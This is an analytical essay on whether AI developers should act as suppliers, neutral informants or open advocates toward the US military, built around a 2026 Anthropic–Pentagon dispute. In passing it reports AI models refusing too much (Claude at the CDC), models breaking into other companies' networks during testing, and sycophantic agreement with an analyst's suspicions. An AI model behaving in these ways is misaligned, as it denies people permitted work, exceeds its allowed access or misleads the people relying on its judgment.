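A military that passes Wei and Shu's test loses little when one vendor refuses one kind of work, because another model can do it. If it fails the test, an "any lawful use" clause gives it limited protection, because the vendor can still go bankrupt, deliver a bad update or supply a model that refuses too much by accident, as Claude did at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. Wiblin says that the Pentagon accepted the same termination conditions from OpenAI that it had called intolerable from Anthropic. If so, the vendor's power to withdraw cannot have been the main objection.

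Redundancy takes time to build. In early March 2026, the military was still using Claude to help identify targets in the war with Iran, days after Hegseth had ordered its removal. Redundancy also doesn't help if every capable vendor refuses a use. Michael wanted several vendors, all on "the same exact terms", which suggests he saw this problem.

### Different rules from every vendor

Michael's third complaint was about how many uses Anthropic prohibited. He told Pirate Wires (2026), an online publication that covers technology and politics, that when he took over the Pentagon's AI work in August 2025, he found 25 pages of restrictions in Anthropic's terms. One barred using Claude to plan missile or bomb strikes, which he regards as ordinary military work. He set out to remove such restrictions from every developer's contract.

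Michael says the talks with Anthropic became a search for exceptions. He described a swarm of hundreds of drones attacking a base at night, too many for people to shoot down, and he says Anthropic agreed that an AI system could fire a laser at them. He then described a barrage of hypersonic missiles that left 90 seconds to respond. He says the company replied that this might also be an exception, but that the Pentagon should call each time it needed one. Anthropic has called this account "patently false", and Michael says 20 people in the room could confirm it. His broader objection, which does not depend on this account, is that nobody can foresee every exception a department of three million people will need.

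The problem grows when the government uses several vendors, as the Pentagon now does. If each vendor had its own long list of banned uses, whether an analyst could draft a strike plan might depend on which model the software called. Two units with identical orders could face different restrictions that no commander had chosen. The lists would also keep changing, as OpenAI's and Google's did in 2024 and 2025. Those changes gave the military more freedom, but companies could also tighten their rules on their own.

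This is a good argument for uniform rules but a weaker one for having no rules beyond the law, because Congress could write a single list of limits for every vendor, or the Pentagon could put one in all its contracts. The department could also program its own software to send each task to a model whose terms permit it. Curtis Langlotz, a Stanford professor of radiology and biomedical data science who contributed to the same collection as Zegart, thinks it is good that commercial models have different values. He believes private companies should not determine military strategy, but that the government should buy whatever offers the best value and should not threaten a company's existence over a difference in values.

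How much trouble inconsistent rules cause also depends on how much each vendor forbids. By the time the talks collapsed, Anthropic was defending only two bans. Officers can learn two exceptions far more easily than 25 pages, but even two can be confusing. Langlotz points out that the public probably understands "mass surveillance" more broadly than federal regulations do, and he asks whether a human is meaningfully in control when a pilot switches on an autopilot that picks targets in a split second. Two vendors could use the same words to ban "fully autonomous" weapons and mean different things.

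### What the military knows about an operation

Whether a use of force is justified depends on facts that officers have and a company in San Francisco usually lacks, such as what the enemy is doing, how much time is left, and who will die if nobody acts. Any rule the company writes will therefore go wrong in situations the company did not foresee. Michael's favorite example is Golden Dome, a proposed missile shield that would operate partly from space. He says no human could distinguish a warhead from a decoy and choose a weapon in the roughly 90 seconds available. Zegart likewise warns that a rigid requirement for human control could handicap the United States even in purely defensive tasks, such as intercepting a nuclear missile.

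Anthropic's behavior gives this argument some support. Michael says the company accepted the drone swarm and missile shield cases after he explained them, which suggests that its original ban was too broad. Amodei had also written that he did not mean to second-guess the military's expertise, much as the physicists who advised on the atomic bomb in 1945 said they had no special competence in politics.

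A company that wants to apply its own rules may also lack the information to do so, as the quarrel over the Maduro raid showed. Anthropic could not know whether officials had respected its terms without learning how they had used Claude, but when its executive asked, Michael accused the company of trying to obtain classified information. A developer without the facts is badly placed to judge individual operations, which is a strong argument for leaving those judgments to officers.

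However, officers need to understand the model as well as the battlefield. A commander may know exactly how a missile attack would unfold but not how often Claude mistakes a decoy for a warhead. Amodei had this in mind when he told CBS News that developers are "the ones who see this technology on the front line". Michael's examples show why a ban on autonomous weapons needs exceptions, but they do not show that any existing model is reliable enough to qualify for one.

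Operational knowledge matters even less for domestic surveillance. Amodei worries that the government could buy publicly available data and use AI to piece together the attitudes and loyalties of most citizens. Michael answered that AI companies buy databases and collect data from the internet on a huge scale, so he saw no reason why the Pentagon should not. An obvious reason is that the government, unlike a company, can arrest people based on what it finds. How much the state should know about its citizens is a question about their rights, and a commander has no more insight into it than a software developer.

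### A duty to sell, or a duty not to interfere

These arguments all concern a company that has already sold its model to the government, and none of them shows that it had to sell. Thayer grants that a company may "criticize the government and decline its business". He objects to a company that enjoys the benefits of being built into military systems while it keeps a veto over lawful operations. His colleague Leigh Ann O'Neill, AFPI's chief legal affairs officer, comes closer to asserting a duty to sell. O'Neill (2026), in *AFPI files amicus brief supporting government authority in Anthropic case*, argues that a company cannot present itself as indispensable to the nation's future and then decide when the nation may use its technology in self-defense. But she, too, is describing a company that chose to enter the defense market.

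If a company may refuse to sell at all, it is not obvious why it should be barred from selling only for some uses. The best answer is that selling with exceptions makes the military dependent on the developer. If a developer stays out of defense work, the military builds its systems around another supplier from the start. But the military may discover how much an exception matters only after it has trained its staff and connected its software, when switching is expensive.

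That answer fits the Anthropic case only loosely. Both bans had been in the Pentagon's terms from the start, and the Pentagon asked for new terms, although O'Neill's statement describes the company as having "later objected" to certain uses. Anthropic also offered to help with a move to another supplier. If dependence is the problem, a developer could remedy it and still act as a gatekeeper by stating its limits before the sale, adding none during the contract, and giving the customer time to leave.

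### Making the supplier role compulsory

Hegseth threatened to use the Defense Production Act, which would have obliged Anthropic to sell. The 1950 act lets the president require companies to accept contracts for national defense and fill them ahead of other orders. An order for steel changes who gets the product first, but Hegseth wanted to use the act to change the terms on which Claude was sold, and perhaps Claude itself. Officials could declare two contract clauses void, but only Anthropic's researchers could train a new Claude without the old refusals.

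Forcing a developer to cooperate would also make Michael's reliability problem worse. He told the *All-In* podcast that a rogue developer could "poison the model" or train it to ignore instructions. He would have more reason to fear this from a developer working against its will, and he would need its cooperation again for every new version.

American law already forces some technology companies to assist national security agencies. Elly Rostoum, writing for the Center for European Policy Analysis (CEPA), points to Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act, under which the government can compel telecommunications providers to help it target foreigners abroad. Congress defined the purpose of that duty and must renew it periodically. To invoke the Defense Production Act, the president need only consider a contract necessary or appropriate to promote the national defense, although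 Rostoum says the act is limited to times of crisis.

In China, Rostoum writes, the law requires companies to support the state's objectives, and they are in no position to refuse. The best-known provision, in the National Intelligence Law of 2017, obliges every organization and citizen to support, assist and cooperate with state intelligence work in accordance with the law. On paper, the Chinese duty also covers only lawful requests. In practice, China and the United States differ in whether a company can refuse and get an independent hearing. Anthropic refused, sued the US government in two courts and won in one, and still sells Claude with its restrictions.

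Rostoum asks whether this freedom puts the United States at a strategic disadvantage. The supply of models shows little sign of one so far, since by May 2026 the Pentagon had agreements with eight companies for its classified networks without compelling any of them. The question would be harder if a reluctant company had a capability that nobody else could match. Ben Thompson, who writes the technology newsletter Stratechery, starts from a similar possibility. As Wiblin summarizes him, Thompson argues that if AI is as powerful as Amodei says, a company building it could come to rival the US military. Thompson says no government will tolerate that, so the company must accept a subordinate position or expect the government to try to destroy it.

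Wiblin replies that this may predict how powerful governments behave without justifying it. He adds that a government that shared Thompson's fear would make rules for the whole industry rather than single out one company over a contract while offering its rivals looser terms. Congress could pass such rules after hearings and attach conditions, as it did for telecommunications providers, whereas Hegseth gave Anthropic three days.

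## The case for developers as neutral informants

A company that leaves every lawful choice to officials can still tell them what they are choosing. Zegart, in the collection by Langlotz and colleagues, scoffed at the theory that only a manufacturer "understands the dangers of its own handiwork", but she was objecting to the veto that Anthropic had supposedly claimed based on that knowledge. A developer acting as an informant shares the knowledge without claiming a veto.

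Defenders of this role rely on the old view that, in a democracy, experts establish the facts and elected officials choose the goals. Philosophers of science have argued since the middle of the twentieth century that no adviser can completely separate facts from goals. A developer also has a conflict of interest, because it sells the models it describes.

### Facts from experts, goals from officials

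The German sociologist Max Weber gave this view its classic form in the early twentieth century, arguing that science can show people what they can do and what they would have to give up to do it, but not what they should want. *Roles for scientists in policymaking* (Roussos 2023) lists four stages at which Weber thought values might influence research: choosing a problem, gathering evidence, accepting an answer, and applying the result. On the usual view, values belong only in the first and last stages. A researcher may study a chemical because she wants to save lives, and a government may ban it because voters care about health, but neither preference should affect whether she concludes that it causes cancer.

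Roussos calls the version of this view that applies to government advice the "neutral advisor ideal". Under this ideal, advisers provide information free of their own moral and political values, and officials make the decision. Roussos describes two democratic arguments for it. The American sociologist W. E. B. Du Bois argued in 1898 that science can guide policy only if the public trusts it, and that the public will trust it only if scientists pursue nothing but the truth. The other argument is that voters choose their officials, and so have some say over the values behind a policy, but do not choose the officials' advisers. If advisers' values influence their advice, they also influence policy, and voters have no say over them.

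Both arguments apply to AI companies. Hegseth's complaint about "unelected tech executives" is a blunt form of the second. Du Bois's point about trust also matters in practice, because an official who suspects that a warning is a bargaining position will discount it even when it is true. Anthropic faced this problem in early 2026, when it defended its ban on autonomous weapons by appealing to both its values and Claude's unreliability. A developer with no position on such weapons could have argued more credibly that its model was unreliable.

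### Pielke's four roles

*The Honest Broker* (2007), by the American political scientist Roger Pielke Jr., describes four roles an expert can take. Pielke illustrates them with a visitor to a town who asks a local expert where to eat. A "pure scientist" offers only research on nutrition. A "science arbiter" answers the visitor's factual questions, such as where the nearest vegan restaurant is. An "issue advocate" steers the visitor to a favorite restaurant. An "honest broker" describes all the restaurants, including some the visitor had not thought of, and leaves the choice to the visitor.

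Pielke thinks the right role depends on how far people agree about goals and how uncertain the facts are. He imagines fifty people in an auditorium. If a tornado is coming, they all want to survive, and information about the storm's path will largely settle what to do. If they have to decide whether to permit abortion in their town, no amount of information will bring them to agree. An arbiter is useful in the first case. In the second, Pielke sees more need for open advocates and honest brokers, and warns that experts who keep acting as arbiters may end up arguing about politics in scientific language.

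Military uses of AI fall on both sides of this contrast. Americans broadly agree that they want a missile shield, so a report on how well a model tells warheads from decoys could settle much of the argument about using it. Large-scale analysis of Americans' personal data is closer to the abortion case. A report that the model makes few mistakes would reassure some people and alarm others, who fear accurate surveillance more than inaccurate surveillance.

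Pielke's *Making sense of science in policy and politics* is harshest about experts who present their advocacy as science. It calls this "stealth issue advocacy" and "the fastest route to pathologically politicizing science". A developer could do this by opposing autonomous weapons on moral grounds but talking only about error rates, or by describing an untested model as ready because it wants the contract. One way to detect the first kind is to ask the company, before testing, what error rate would satisfy it. If the model reaches that rate and the company still objects, it had another reason. Anthropic gave both of its reasons, so by Pielke's standard it was an open advocate.

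### Answering questions or laying out options

The informant role combines Pielke's arbiter and his honest broker, which require different things of a company. Suppose the military wants a model to pick out hostile vehicles in drone footage. As an arbiter, the developer answers officers' questions, such as how often the model mistakes a farmer's pickup for an armed one, or how much worse it does at night. As an honest broker, it also tells them things they did not ask, such as that two analysts could check every alert, that a small program built only to recognize vehicles might do better than a language model, and that a competitor's model might make fewer mistakes.

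An arbiter answers only the questions it is asked, and officers who are new to language models may not know what to ask. A developer acting as a broker has to understand what the officers are trying to achieve, which on a classified project means learning about the operation, and it has to describe options that would cost it the sale. A company can reasonably be expected to answer questions about its own model, but it is poorly placed to be an honest broker on whether to buy that model. Pielke says that a single expert can rarely play either role well on a heated issue, and that committees connected to policymakers do it best. Such a committee could hear the developer's account of its model alongside several others.

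A review of Pielke's book in American Scientist (2008) objects that his contrast is too neat, because new knowledge can turn a dispute about values into one that facts constrain. It also argues that experts do not always help by widening the choice. In Britain, the Warnock committee of 1984 eased a bitter argument over embryo research by setting a 14-day limit, after which researchers may not experiment on an embryo. Similarly, if every competent tester found that no existing model could safely choose targets in a city, a report that ruled out that option would serve officials better than one that kept it open. The review recommends that advisers act as "honest brokers of scientific alternatives", who disclose the limits of their information and how uncertain they are. A developer could do that more convincingly than it could survey the Pentagon's whole range of choices.

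Sheila Jasanoff, a scholar of science and law, doubted that advisers can keep to the facts even when officials tell them to. Her book *The Fifth Branch* (1990) studies the expert committees that advise American regulators, and its title suggests that they have become an unofficial branch of government. Roussos recounts one of her cases, in which the Environmental Protection Agency asked scientists to judge the safety of a pesticide. Because they knew what the agency would do with their answer, they began to consider what farmers would use instead and how the ruling would affect later cases. Jasanoff called such work "a hybrid activity" that mixes evidence with social and political judgment. In practice, the advisers help set the boundary between science and policy.

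She also observed that these committees lack many of the safeguards of ordinary administrative decisions. Few laypeople take part, hardly anyone cross-examines the experts, and the committees seldom explain their recommendations in detail. A developer that advises the Pentagon in classified meetings faces even fewer checks, since most people who might challenge its advice never learn what it was. Its engineers are also likely to drift as the pesticide scientists did, because someone who works beside a targeting team for six months will form opinions about targeting.

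### How much evidence is enough

Jasanoff's advisers strayed into policy, but even the most disciplined adviser arguably makes value judgments. Rudner (1953) argued in *The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments* that scientists accept or reject hypotheses, and because evidence never proves a hypothesis completely, they must decide when it is strong enough to accept one. How strong it must be depends on how serious a mistake would be. We should be more certain that a drug contains no lethal dose of poison than that a batch of belt buckles is free of defects. Rudner concluded that scientists make ethical judgments while doing science, not only when choosing a topic. He wondered how sure the Manhattan Project scientists had been that their first bomb would not set off an uncontrollable chain reaction, and why they thought that was sure enough.

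The philosopher Carl Hempel later called the chance of wrongly accepting or rejecting a hypothesis "inductive risk". Douglas (2000) showed in *Inductive Risk and Values in Science* that researchers also risk error well before they announce a conclusion, when they choose a method, classify what they observe, or interpret the results. Each error may hurt people outside the laboratory. In her view, scientists who can foresee such harm have to take it into account.

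In her 2009 book *Science, Policy, and the Value-Free Ideal*, Douglas distinguishes a direct role for values from an indirect one, according to a review in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews. In the direct role, a value is itself a reason for a decision, as when a researcher studies a disease because it kills children. In the indirect role, a value only helps the researcher decide how much uncertainty to tolerate. Douglas allows only the indirect role when researchers are judging what is true. A developer breaks this rule if it reports a weapon as unreliable because it dislikes weapons, but it does what Douglas recommends if it demands more testing because the weapon could kill bystanders.

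### A loose setting and a strict one

Defenders of the neutral informant role can reply that a developer need not decide how much evidence is enough, because it can report the numbers, with their uncertainty, and let officials decide. Suppose a developer tests its model on footage of 50 hostile and 10,000 civilian vehicles, using two settings that differ in how readily the model calls a vehicle hostile.

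| | Loose setting | Strict setting |
|---|---|---|
| Hostile vehicles found | 48 of 50 | 40 of 50 |
| Hostile vehicles missed | 2 | 10 |
| Civilian vehicles misidentified as hostile | 100 of 10,000 | 10 of 10,000 |
| "Hostile" labels that are correct | 48 of 148 (32%) | 40 of 50 (80%) |
| All vehicles labeled correctly | 99.0% | 99.8% |

The last row is almost useless, though a sales brochure might list it first. A program that called every vehicle civilian would be right 99.5 percent of the time, more often than the loose setting, but it would never find a hostile vehicle.

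The loose setting misses 2 hostile vehicles and misidentifies 100 civilian ones, while the strict setting misses 10 and misidentifies 10. The strict setting therefore misidentifies 90 fewer civilian vehicles but misses 8 more hostile ones, so the loose setting is better only if missing a hostile vehicle is more than 90/8, or 11.25, times as bad as misidentifying a civilian one. An officer protecting a crowded base from truck bombs might think it is, while an officer looking for supply trucks near a market might not. The developer can report these error counts and calculate the ratio, but it cannot say which setting is right without putting a value on the lives at stake.

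The answer also depends on what happens after the model labels a vehicle. If an analyst then checks the footage, a false alarm wastes a few minutes, but if a drone fires, the same error may kill a family. The philosopher Richard Jeffrey raised this point against Rudner in *Valuation and Acceptance of Scientific Hypotheses* (1956), arguing that a scientist's job is to assign probabilities to hypotheses, not to accept or reject them. His example was a batch of polio vaccine that has passed a test for live virus. Calling the batch safe doesn't specify who will receive it, and the evidence might be good enough for pet monkeys but not for children.

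Jeffrey's argument applies especially well to general-purpose models, because the seller often doesn't know what the buyer will do with them. A seller that knows nothing about an operation cannot estimate *m* and *c* for it, so it has good reason to report the figures and let the buyer choose the setting.

The buyer also has to supply the share of vehicles on the road that are hostile, which officers can estimate and the developer usually can't. In the test, it was about one in 200. On a road where only 5 vehicles in 10,005 were hostile, the loose setting would find nearly all of them but also label about 100 civilian vehicles hostile, so fewer than one "hostile" label in 20 would be correct. An honest report would therefore include a warning that the 32 percent in the table applies only to traffic like that in the test.

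### Judgments inside the numbers

Rudner anticipated the reply that scientists need only report probabilities. He answered that a scientist who reports a probability has accepted the hypothesis that the probability is that number, and so must have decided that the evidence for it was good enough. The vehicle test, for example, included only 50 hostile vehicles, so finding 48 of them is compatible with a true success rate of anywhere from about 86 to 99 percent at the usual 95 percent confidence level. A developer who insisted on 99 percent confidence would have to report a wider range. Rudner quoted a statistics textbook's remark that there is "nothing sacred" about the usual levels.

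Someone also had to decide which 50 vehicles were hostile. A pickup with a rifle on the seat might belong to a fighter or a shepherd. If the labelers counted doubtful vehicles as civilian, the model would appear to make more false alarms than if they had counted them as hostile. Douglas's main example shows how much such decisions can matter. In 1978 Richard Kociba and other toxicologists at Dow Chemical published a two-year study of rats that had received dioxin, a toxic pollutant. Regulators relied heavily on its count of liver tumors. Pathologists have examined the same liver slides at least three times, for Dow's original study, for the EPA in 1980, and for the paper industry in 1990, and have come up with different counts.

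The seven pathologists of 1990 had new standards meant to make classification clearer, but they disagreed so often that they settled cases by majority vote. After their review, the state of Maine relaxed its dioxin rules. A pathologist could understate dioxin's danger by counting every doubtful growth as harmless, or overstate it by counting them all as cancer. Hiding the dose from the pathologists would not have removed the problem, because the heavily dosed livers were visibly damaged. The study also had only 50 female rats at each dose, too few to detect a one-percentage-point increase in cancer, which would mean a great many cases in a human population. A small test of an AI model can miss rare failures in the same way. A model that handles 50 simulated engagements without a mistake could still fail in as many as 6 percent of real ones.

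Other philosophers have extended Rudner's argument from research to advice. Steele, in *The scientist qua policy advisor makes value judgments*, argues that advisers cannot avoid value judgments for practical reasons, including the form in which they must communicate their results. Gregor Betz defends the neutral ideal by pointing to the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, the UN body that reports to governments on climate science. *The example of the IPCC does not vindicate the Value Free Ideal* replies that the panel, too, must translate its findings into terms governments can use.

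Language models make the translation harder. A program built to recognize vehicles usually produces a score, and the buyer can decide how high the score must be before anyone acts. A language model often just answers in words. Whether it writes "hostile", "possibly hostile" or "unclear" depends on how the developer trained it and how the user phrased the request. The developer may have chosen something like the loose setting months earlier, without thinking about vehicles. To leave the choice to officials, it would have to find out how readily its model calls a vehicle hostile and give them a way to adjust that.

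These difficulties affect some reports more than others. *Making Uncertainties Explicit* argues that advisers can achieve Jeffrey's ideal when their choice of methods adds little uncertainty and nobody is likely to manipulate or misunderstand what they report. A large test on labeled footage, with results read by trained analysts, comes close to meeting both conditions, but a forecast of how a new model will behave in a war unlike any in its training does not. Rudner thought scientists would become more objective by stating precisely which value judgments they had made. A developer can do this by explaining how it labeled the doubtful vehicles and how the results would change with different labels.

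Some critics think an adviser who reports only ranges is avoiding a duty. In *Uncertainties, Values, and Climate Targets*, Frisch (2020) calls this duty the "no-passing-the-buck principle" and argues that scientists who hedge everything can violate it. An officer with ten minutes to read may need someone to say plainly that the model is not fit for the job. A developer can say so and remain an informant if the officer has already stated how many mistakes are acceptable, because the developer is then only comparing its results with the officer's standard. If the officer has set no standard, the developer has to use its own and is then advising on the decision itself.

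### An adviser with something to sell

*Devaluing Science*, in The New Atlantis, describes Pielke's honest broker as someone who "has no stake or stated interest in the outcome". A developer has a stake in nearly everything it tells the Pentagon about its models. It earns more if officials believe that a model works, that the next one will work better, and that waiting would be dangerous. These incentives can distort a report even if nobody lies. The dioxin slides show how much room doubtful cases leave for such distortion, and each company would label thousands of them when testing its own product.

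Khlaaf, the AI Now Institute's chief scientist, told The Intercept that the frontier companies' risk forecasts have offered little evidence and have favored "self-beneficial skewed risks", such as an AI arms race and speculative threats to human existence. Warnings of that kind can help sales because they imply that the product is enormously powerful and that the country needs it before its rivals get it. Reports of ordinary failures, such as misreading license plates in the rain, don't help sales in this way. But a developer could also overstate ordinary failures to avoid blame or to support a ban it wants for other reasons, so officials cannot correct for the bias by simply discounting every claim.

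However, excluding the companies that sell the models would deprive the government of much of what it needs to know. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2025), a Washington think tank, found that technical expertise in advanced AI was still concentrated in a handful of companies and that the government was trying to catch up. That finding doesn't establish how much the companies know about their models' behavior in war. Governments also use the work of experts with conflicts of interest in other fields. Drug companies run the trials of their own drugs, and the Food and Drug Administration then examines the data. Dow had an interest in the result of its dioxin study, but the slides survived, so the EPA could have someone else read them. A company's interest in the outcome does less damage when outsiders can examine the raw evidence.

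### What the Pentagon's contracts require

The Pentagon has already written a version of the informant role into its contracts. Its four agreements of July 2025 require briefings, comments on strategy and risk forecasts. Records that The Intercept obtained also show an exchange of test data and a program of joint exercises. The Pentagon may give the companies test datasets for military uses, which its contracts call "benchmarks datasets".

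The companies' briefings may also describe likely applications and predict how the technology will develop. Engineers and policy experts from all four companies take part in tabletop exercises, in which participants talk through a simulated crisis or operation. Google is also to lead seminars on "responsible AI" and brief officials on how America's adversaries use AI.

The contracts justify the risk forecasts by stating that "Frontier AI labs have advanced risk forecasting tradecraft", which can help the Pentagon "avoid strategic surprise". Khlaaf disputed that, pointing to recent disclosures by OpenAI and Anthropic that their models had broken into other companies' networks during testing. She questioned whether such firms should help design the safeguards.

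Parts of these terms fit Pielke's arbiter well. Shared test data is especially useful because a company that knows what the military wants to measure can report on that instead of its own favorite benchmarks. The tabletop exercises could show officers how a model fails before anyone depends on it. Commenting on strategy is closer to the honest broker's work, and the conflict of interest is worst there because Google is unlikely to tell the Pentagon to buy less AI.

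The contracts also combine advice with product development, describing the exchange as a way to refine the models for "intelligence analysis, cybersecurity, and autonomous systems". Sophia Goodfriend, a research fellow at Cambridge who studies AI in war, told The Intercept that engineers were working "in lockstep" with the department. An engineer who has spent months improving a system for an officer will find it hard to tell that officer it should not go into service. OpenAI's deal for classified networks has a section headed "Testing, Evaluation, and Refinement of OpenAI Mission Models", so the company appears to help test the models it refines. The Intercept found that the government had blacked out everything under that heading.

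The released terms include much about meetings but little about evidence. A company could fulfill its duty to brief officials on "frontier AI model performance" with a set of slides, and the published wording doesn't require it to hand over the underlying test results. Under the contracts, the companies' advice is also part of a paid relationship that the Pentagon can end, so they have a reason to avoid annoying officials.

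### What a credible report would contain

A capability report that officials could rely on would have to survive a reader who distrusted its author. It would therefore need at least the following:

- the exact version of the model, the instructions it ran under, and the software around it
- the task and the conditions of the test, and the conditions the developer did not test
- who labeled the test data, and how they treated doubtful cases
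- both kinds of error at several settings, with ranges, and never a single figure for accuracy
- how people, or a simpler program, did on the same task
- the developer's financial interest, and any public position it has taken on the use
- the complete inputs and outputs, kept so that someone else can score them again

The untested conditions deserve more attention than they usually get. Langlotz, the Stanford radiology professor, notes that the performance of a medical AI system can change dramatically on new sources of data. Similarly, a model that analyzes footage of one country's roads well may do badly in another country. If a developer states which conditions its evidence doesn't cover, officers can test the model on footage from the place where they plan to use it.

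The Pentagon could check such a report itself, and as the buyer it has reason to. Its record so far is hard to judge because, when DefenseScoop asked, its AI office did not fully explain whether or how it had vetted the four companies' models before the 2025 awards. In comments republished by the AI Now Institute, Khlaaf said that commercial models pose a greater safety and security threat than models built for military use, and that officials had disregarded this. She accepts that some experimental contracts may not need risk assessments, but says contracts for critical national security work do.

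Another possibility is federally funded research centers, nonprofit institutions such as MITRE, the Institute for Defense Analyses and MIT's Lincoln Laboratory that work for government sponsors under long-term agreements. The Federation of American Scientists, a policy research group, published a proposal to have such centers assess advanced models for the federal agencies that must decide how to classify the models. The agreements restrict outside work, so the centers do not depend on money from the developers they would assess. They have worked on AI and cybersecurity, and already deal with the agencies concerned. The proposal acknowledges that another assessor would add time and cost. The added time would be a serious obstacle at the Pentagon, where Hegseth wants new models in service within 30 days of their public release.

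The Pentagon sponsors several of these centers, so they would be independent of the seller but not of the buyer. A department in a hurry to deploy a model may be as unhappy with a bad result as the company is. Congress could reduce this problem by requiring that its armed services committees receive each assessment and the developer's report at the same time as the Pentagon. A developer would then have to describe its model in the same terms to the officials who want to use it and the legislators who fund its purchase.

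## The case for developers as open advocates

A developer may also have an opinion on whether officials should use its model on their own citizens, a question that the model's failure rate does not settle. Defenders of the advocate role want the developer to argue for that opinion openly, before the public and lawmakers, and then to supply the model even if it loses the argument.

### Taking the worry to Congress

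Anne Neuberger, a deputy national security adviser under President Biden, thinks Anthropic should have acted as an open advocate. In CNAS's *Bridging Washington and Silicon Valley* (2026), she wrote that the company "overreached" by pressing for restrictions that went beyond the law. She does not want a company with "zero accountability for protecting the nation" adding to the limits that Congress and the courts have set.

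Neuberger shared some of Anthropic's concern about surveillance. The government cannot legally collect Americans' data in bulk, but it can buy such data from brokers. She could not see why the Pentagon wanted to be free to analyze that data with AI, since the FBI would normally look for unknown terrorists inside the country. If Anthropic thought the law was inadequate, she wrote, it should have explained to Congress what AI could do and argued for new legislation.

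She thinks neither side knows enough to set the rules alone. Developers lack classified intelligence about threats, and they don't understand military principles such as proportionality, which forbids attacks whose expected harm to civilians is excessive compared with the military gain. Officials don't understand the unusual ways models fail. Neuberger's example is sycophancy, a model's tendency to shift its answers to please the user. A model might agree with an analyst who already suspects someone. She wants a permanent version of the "listening tour" that the Pentagon held after Google gave up Project Maven, a contract to analyze drone footage with AI. That tour led to the Pentagon's first principles for responsible AI.

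Her account of the dispute omits that the Pentagon, not Anthropic, had asked for new terms. This weakens the charge that Anthropic overreached, but not her claim that limits on surveillance should come from Congress. Two months before her essay appeared, Amodei had started to do what she recommends.

### What developers have asked for

In his January 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei proposed that democracies use AI for national defense in every way "except those which would make us more like our autocratic adversaries". He called mass surveillance and mass propaganda aimed at a country's own people "entirely illegitimate". He argued that existing law might not prevent such surveillance, because the government could probably record every conversation held in public without violating the Constitution. Until recently those recordings would have been nearly useless, since nobody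 could have listened to them all, but AI could transcribe them and work out who is loyal to the government. He said he would support civil liberties legislation, or even a constitutional amendment, to prevent such abuses.

He was less strict about fully autonomous weapons, which he thinks have legitimate uses in defending democracies. His main fear was that they would leave too few "fingers on the button", letting a handful of people run an army of drones without anyone else's cooperation. He called for great caution and more oversight, perhaps by branches of government other than the executive.

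The essay and Anthropic's contract terms did not match. The contract banned lethal autonomous warfare, which the essay would allow with safeguards. The essay also drew a red line at propaganda, which was not one of the two bans Anthropic defended to the end. The terms may differ from the essay because the contract covered the current Claude, which Amodei considers too unreliable to run a weapon, while the essay concerned much more powerful future systems.

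In June, Amodei made his proposals more specific in *Policy on the AI Exponential*. He asked for a law to stop the government buying Americans' data for bulk analysis, and for a ban on using fully autonomous weapons inside the country, including by the police. He also wrote that courts and legislators should oversee such weapons, perhaps through an "off switch" that judges or a legal panel could control.

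However, he presented these as ideas to consider. The essay announced two detailed proposals, on safety testing of frontier models and on job losses, that Anthropic planned to support with substantial money. The testing proposal would let the government block a model because of risks such as biological weapons or cyberattacks, but it would not restrict how the government itself uses models. Amodei said Anthropic had supported state laws in California, New York and Illinois, which require developers to be open about safety. He also praised two pending federal bills on exports of chips and chipmaking equipment, but he named no bill on military AI. Anthropic has followed Neuberger's advice in essays, but there is little public sign that it has put as much effort into a surveillance law as into its other causes.

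### Researchers and employees who argue for themselves

Individual scientists, as well as companies, can be advocates. In *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, Fujimoto and Benz (2026) urge scientists to take on this role. Both work at the Pacific Northwest National Laboratory, a US government laboratory, and write in their own names. They argue that arms control has reduced earlier dangers, but that diplomats have no way to check compliance with limits on AI.

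Inspectors enforcing the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty had to tell the banned Soviet SS-20 missile from the permitted SS-25, which looked the same from the outside. They did it by measuring the neutrons each missile gave off. Nobody has a comparable instrument that can show whether a model will escalate a crisis, and Fujimoto and Benz want AI researchers to help invent one. Fujimoto and Benz also suggest monitoring how much computing power each country uses for military AI, on the untested theory that computing power predicts danger better in military AI than in civilian AI.

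Fujimoto and Benz acknowledge serious objections. Inspections can expose a country's weaknesses to its enemies. The Biological Weapons Convention has gone decades without a formal verification system, partly because the same research serves medicine and war, and software is even easier to hide. New START, the treaty that limited American and Russian nuclear warheads, expired in February 2026. Fujimoto and Benz reply that these obstacles make the problem more urgent. That does not make a treaty more likely, but research on verification could be useful without one, because Congress would need similar tools to enforce limits on the Pentagon.

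On March 13, 2026, employees of OpenAI and Google, acting in their personal capacities, also filed a brief supporting Anthropic in the D.C. Circuit. In the California case, 38 people working at major AI companies warned that the government's measures would "chill open deliberation" among those who best understand the technology and its potential for "catastrophic misuse", according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California.

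Because these employees were defending a competitor, their argument ran against their employers' commercial interest and is more credible than most corporate advocacy. But they have less to offer than a company does, because they cannot commit their employers to anything and confidentiality rules presumably limit what they can reveal about unreleased models.

### What the companies spend

Companies usually spend money on advocacy as well as publishing essays. Lobbyists received almost $130 million for AI-related work in 2025, a record, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI Influence Spending Booms, Signaling Monumental Clashes Ahead*. In early 2026, six companies, including Alphabet, Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic, employed a total of 307 lobbyists, or one for every two members of Congress, according to Fortune (2026).

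Anthropic and OpenAI still spend little on lobbying by industry standards. In the first quarter of 2026, Anthropic spent $1.6 million on federal lobbying and OpenAI spent $1 million, according to Axios' *Anthropic outspends OpenAI in biggest-ever lobbying quarter* (2026). Quartz (2026) reported that these figures rose to $1.97 million and $1.2 million in the second quarter. Anthropic spent more in those six months than in all of 2025. Meta spent $5.8 million in the third quarter of 2025 alone, according to Axios' *Meta tops spending again as AI lobbying heats up* (2025).

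Spending on elections can be much larger than spending on lobbying. *Big AI Spends Big On Lobbying*, citing the New York Times, puts Meta's budget for electing state officials friendly to AI at $65 million. That is about 18 times what Anthropic spent on federal lobbying in the first half of 2026.

None of these totals shows how much the companies spent lobbying on military uses of AI. Axios' *Anthropic ramps up lobbying spending amid AI policy fights* (2026) reports that Anthropic's lobbying in the second quarter focused on export controls, cybersecurity and AI safety standards, among other issues.

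### What open argument offers the public

When a developer advocates openly, the public can learn things that a private briefing would keep inside an agency. Few voters would guess that AI could be used to judge their loyalty from legally held recordings that were previously useless. Once a developer has explained this, civil liberties groups, rival companies and the Pentagon can all dispute it, and a legislator who knows little about AI can hear several views.

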